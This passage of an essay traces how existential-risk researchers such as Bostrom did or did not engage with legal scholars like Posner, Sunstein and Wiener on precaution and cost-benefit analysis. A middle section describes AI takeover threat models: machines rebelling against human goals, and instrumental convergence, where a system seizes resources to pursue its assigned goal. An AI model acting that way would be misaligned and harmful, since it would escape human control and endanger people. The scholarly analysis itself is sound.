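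Bostrom and Posner were both responding to the public controversy over whether colliders like Brookhaven's could destroy the planet, and Bostrom's sources included a 1999 physics article on the question. That is enough to explain why they proposed the same remedy for the same reason. The match would not be good evidence that Bostrom had read Posner, even if Posner had published first.

Bostrom also touched on the precautionary principle, citing a handbook and an article in *Science*. He thought its core wisdom was that people have to act on the risk as they can judge it at the time. For example, the builders of the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but they didn't know that, so in Bostrom's view the first test carried an existential risk. He added that stronger versions of the principle, such as those about who bears the burden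 of proof, "can easily become unreasonably simplistic". His distinction is roughly the one Sunstein drew between weak and strong precaution. Sunstein was publishing his paralysis objection to the strong form that same year, but Bostrom didn't raise it.

Bostrom's paper treats side effects unevenly. He compared how one technology changes the danger from another, and he noted that surveillance could help dictators as well as protect the public. He gave less scrutiny to his most drastic proposal, which dealt with a country that refuses to join controls on self-copying nanotechnology. If persuasion failed, he thought other states should be ready to use force, even preemptively. He wanted the force to be no greater than necessary and raised the possibility of compensating the country's people. But he did not discuss whether a strike might start a nuclear war, which he listed elsewhere in the paper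 as an existential risk. An official following Graham and Wiener's checklist would have had to consider that possibility.

### Bostrom's paper of 2013

Eleven years later, Posner's *Catastrophe* and Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* were in print. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* lists both in its references, but still nothing by Wiener.

Bostrom cites Posner twice. He first cites him as one of four sources for the statement that even a small probability of existential catastrophe could matter a great deal in practice. He then includes Posner and Sunstein in a note listing six recent works that take a broad look at global catastrophic risks. Neither citation counts as engagement, because Bostrom's argument would be the same without them.

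He had something to gain from engaging with Posner on the value of future people. Bostrom supposes that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

or a hundred times as much as saving a million people. Posner had considered a similar number, Adrian Kent's 10¹⁷, and seen that it would justify spending more than the world produces. Bostrom doesn't answer this objection. He does admit in a note that there are unresolved problems with very small chances of very large values, but the note does not mention Posner.

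Bostrom could reasonably reply that he was not setting a government's budget. He offered maxipok to help altruists decide where to direct limited effort, and they need a ranking more than a spending limit. Still, the paper did not use cost-benefit analysis, even though he knew the book that had applied it to extinction.

Much of the 2013 paper repeats the 2002 paper, including the passages on maximin, public goods and trial and error. The repeated passages can't show any influence from books published between the two papers. Two other passages have no counterpart in the 2002 policy recommendations, and both resemble the legal scholars' work.

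In one of them, Bostrom warns that imperfect institutions may do harm when they try to act before a catastrophe. Leaders could exploit speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and the result could "easily be a net increase in existential risk". Wiener had made this point against Posner in 2005, using the invasion of Iraq as one of his examples. The point is also a useful correction to Bostrom's own earlier proposal about preemptive force. But Bostrom blamed the political exploitation of threats that nobody can measure, whereas Graham and Wiener blamed officials who neglect people with no voice in a decision. Bostrom's explanation could have come from following the news in 2003 rather than from reading legal scholarship.

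The other passage is about keeping options open. Bostrom thinks humanity may be confused about what is ultimately valuable, so he sees great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, people's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle also supports keeping options open under uncertainty, but his uncertainty was about how much the planet would warm rather than what would make a future good.

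Bostrom gives no source for the point about option value. He may have taken it from Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, which is in the reference list and sets out Sunstein's principle at length. But economists had been writing about option value for decades by then, and Bostrom had read economists too.

### The 2008 volume

Bostrom knew of Posner by 2008, because Posner wrote the chapter on public policy in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published that year. The editors conceived the book in Oxford in 2004, the year Posner's *Catastrophe* came out.

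The book's structure may owe something to Posner. After a background section, it covers risks from nature, then from unintended consequences, then from hostile acts. Parson lists Posner's four categories as natural catastrophes, scientific accidents, the unintended consequences of productive activity, and intentional catastrophes. Combining the second and third gives almost exactly the editors' scheme. In 2002, Bostrom had instead sorted disasters by how they would end humanity's prospects, calling sudden extinction a "bang" and slower failures "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers".

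The change is weak evidence, since insurers and prosecutors have always distinguished between nature, accident and malice. According to Baum's *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009), the editors counted any event that causes roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Their threshold includes the 1918 influenza, which Posner's book had excluded as too small, so they did not adopt his.

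In the foreword, the cosmologist Martin Rees recommends multiplying probability by consequences, as people do when they buy insurance, and concludes that some of the book's scenarios deserve more attention. Posner would have agreed, but Rees could easily have reached this view without Posner's work.

### The results

The table includes some later texts for comparison. Each row is about one argument, so a text can appear more than once.

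| Text | Argument compared | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Sunstein: strong precaution forbids every course | Bypassed | He calls strong versions simplistic but does not give this reason. |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Graham and Wiener: countervailing risks | Rederived in part | He compares risks between technologies, but not the risks of a preemptive strike. |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Posner: political reasons for neglect | Bypassed | He explains neglect through psychology and cites no legal scholar. |
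| Bostrom, 2013 | Posner: cost-benefit analysis of extinction | Bypassed | He lists Posner twice but uses neither his method nor his numbers. |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Wiener: precautions may cause catastrophes | Rederived | He warns of a net increase in existential risk and cites nothing by Wiener. |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Sunstein: paying to keep options open | Rederived, perhaps not independently | He gives no source, but Sunstein's book is in his reference list. |
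| Phillips-Robins, 2022 | Sunstein: strong precaution forbids every course | Engaged | He credits Sunstein and applies the objection to AI. |
| Winter and colleagues, 2023 | Sunstein and Rowell: a zero discount rate can delay protection | Engaged | They state the objection and answer it. |
| Shulman and Thornley | Posner: cost-benefit analysis of extinction | Cited, not engaged | They call him a precedent but use none of his figures. |

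None of the early texts engages with the legal scholars. Phillips-Robins does, and so do Winter and colleagues. They were all trying to change how American agencies analyse regulations, and their readers would have known Sunstein as a former head of the office that reviews those analyses, so ignoring his objections would have been a mistake. Bostrom was writing for philosophers and futurists, who did not expect him to answer Sunstein.

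Six texts are too few to establish what researchers across the field had read, and the early ones are more about existential risk than AI governance. A fuller check would also cover Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), and the research agenda that the Legal Priorities Project published in 2021.

A larger sample would still leave some doubt, because authors forget where they learned things or learn them in conversation. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote in their acknowledgements that they despaired of listing "even our most direct and immediate intellectual debts". Wiener's absence from Bostrom's reference lists is good evidence that Bostrom wasn't working from Wiener's texts, but only weak evidence that he had never heard the argument.

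### Posner on intelligent machines

Posner similarly neglected the researchers on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded under an earlier name, published the post *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*. It collects passages from *Catastrophe* and describes Posner's analysis as apparently independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

Posner included artificial intelligence among possible scientific accidents, along with particle accelerators and nanotechnology. He thought slowing technology down might be the right response, since technology causes these risks. He thought machines with human intelligence might appear some day, perhaps within decades, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was probably right that they would then surpass it. He wrote that people might turn out to be "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees", and that robots might have as little regard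 for them as people have for other primates.

According to MIRI, Posner seems to have known only Kurzweil's 1999 work on the subject. The post lists more than a dozen earlier writers he appears to have missed, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The conclusion is plausible, but like the check on Bostrom, it relies on missing citations. It is weakest for Bill Joy, a computer scientist who argued in *Wired* in 2000 that new technologies might make people obsolete. His article caused enough controversy for Bostrom to mention it in 2002, and Posner could have known about it without citing it.

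Parson gives a different impression. He writes that Posner quickly dismisses superintelligent machines because they would need decades of scientific advance, though Posner also describes the film *The Matrix* in detail and with affection. The passages that MIRI quotes fit this reading surprisingly well. Posner took the danger seriously as a possibility, but he chose the strangelet accident as his example of a scientific disaster and never did the calculations for AI that he did for colliders and asteroids.

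By Posner's own method, a delay of decades was a poor reason to leave AI out. At a discount rate of 3 percent, his $600 trillion loss from extinction is worth about $247 trillion today if it is thirty years away. Removing a 1-in-10-million chance of it would therefore be worth about $25 million, or six years of NASA's spending at the time on its asteroid catalogue. Posner could have answered that nobody in 2004 knew what to buy with the money, which is Parson's objection to budgets based on total losses. He could also have said that little would be lost by waiting to learn more. But both arguments are about what spending could achieve, rather than how far away the loss is.

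### Rebellion and instrumental convergence

MIRI identifies one major difference between Posner and the researchers on AI. Posner worried about machines that become self-aware, reconsider the goals people gave them, and decide not to be "bossed around by a dumber species" any longer, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about machines that keep their goals.

Their argument is called instrumental convergence. A powerful system can achieve almost any final goal more fully with more resources, and people need some of those resources to live. In Bostrom's 2002 paper, people tell a superintelligent system to solve a mathematical problem. It turns the whole solar system into a giant calculator, because more matter would provide more computing power. This kills the person who asked the question, even though the system is not hostile and is still solving the problem it was given.

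The difference matters for choosing a precaution. If the danger is rebellion, engineers might try to build machines that never become self-aware or never question their instructions. This would not help with the calculator, which is dangerous because it follows its instructions. Its designers would have to give it a goal that leaves room for people, or limit what it can get hold of. Bostrom had already dismissed the version familiar from films, writing in a note that the chance of humanity dying in a conventional war with robots of roughly human ability was extremely small.

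MIRI's contrast is a little too simple. Posner also wrote that a robot need not be conscious to be destructive, and that robots might be indiscriminately destructive unless people programmed them carefully. That is close to what Bostrom called "badly programmed superintelligence". The comparison with chimpanzees isn't about rebellion either, because people have mostly harmed chimpanzees to get their forests. Posner had the right example, but not the general argument that machines with almost any goal might treat people the same way.

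Posner and Bostrom also disagreed about how fast technology should develop. Posner had often been wary of regulation, but he was the more cautious of the two about AI and thought that slowing technology down might be right. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because he expected it to help against other dangers.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think research on existential risk has neglected other fields in a more damaging way. They argue that its methods of assessing risk have fallen behind those of climate science and disaster risk reduction, the study of how to limit harm from disasters such as floods and earthquakes.

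Researchers on existential risk tend to take one hazard at a time and ask whether it could kill everyone. Newer methods divide a risk into the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the response. For a volcano, the eruption is the hazard. A port or data cable nearby is exposed, and it is vulnerable if there is no backup. A government's response may limit the damage or spread it. Researchers using these methods would consider whether a moderate eruption near critical infrastructure could be catastrophic, while those looking only for eruptions big enough to kill everyone would ignore it. Cremer and Kemp cite Ord's focus on supervolcanoes as an example of the narrower approach. They would ask how much something adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world, instead of whether it "is" an existential risk.

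Reading Posner would not have solved this problem, because he also assessed hazards one at a time, multiplying each one's probability by its loss. Wiener would have been more useful. Cremer and Kemp call the danger that a response does more harm than good "response risk", which is very close to a countervailing risk. Their example is Bostrom's later proposal for extreme surveillance and policing to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation. They point out that an authoritarian state might take over such a system.

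Bostrom acknowledged in his 2013 paper that monitoring the whole world's population would create very significant existential risks of its own, such as a permanent totalitarian regime. The remaining disagreement is about who should decide whether such a risk is worth taking. Cremer and Kemp want the public to deliberate about it, because they think the field's most influential writers hold unusual values. For example, under Bostrom's definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put that in the same category as extinction through nuclear war.

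They also object to the priority that the field gives to AI. In their view, the field ranks AI above climate change, despite having far more data on climate change, because nobody can rule out the stories in which AI kills everyone. A field that searches for a single hazard of that kind, they say, "will end up writing science fiction". They criticise Ord for basing his estimate on a questionable survey of AI researchers, and for recommending research on safe AI rather than a delay or halt to AI development.

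Some earlier work weakens the general charge of isolation. Matheny's calculation about asteroids and Baum's study of nuclear explosives for asteroid deflection both appeared in *Risk Analysis*, and Baum's study used the risk-risk method directly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had shown how to allow for a mistake in the argument behind an estimate. These examples show that some researchers were borrowing from the wider study of risk, but they don't answer the criticism about exposure and vulnerability.

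Bostrom had also given a reason in 2013 to be wary of established methods. He feared that if funding for existential risk research increased, too much of it would go to relatively minor risks, because existing disciplines could study those with familiar tools. Studying machine superintelligence and future advances in synthetic biology would require new tools. He compared a danger that nobody can assess to a cave that may contain a hungry lion, which is unsafe as long as you can't tell whether the lion is there.

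This is the real disagreement with Cremer and Kemp, and each side is partly right. Having plenty of data on climate change does not make it more dangerous than AI. But many risks are poorly understood, and that alone doesn't make them more dangerous than a risk with clear warning signs. Ranking them requires some evidence about the dangers themselves. Such evidence is starting to accumulate for AI, since investigators can now study real cases in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.
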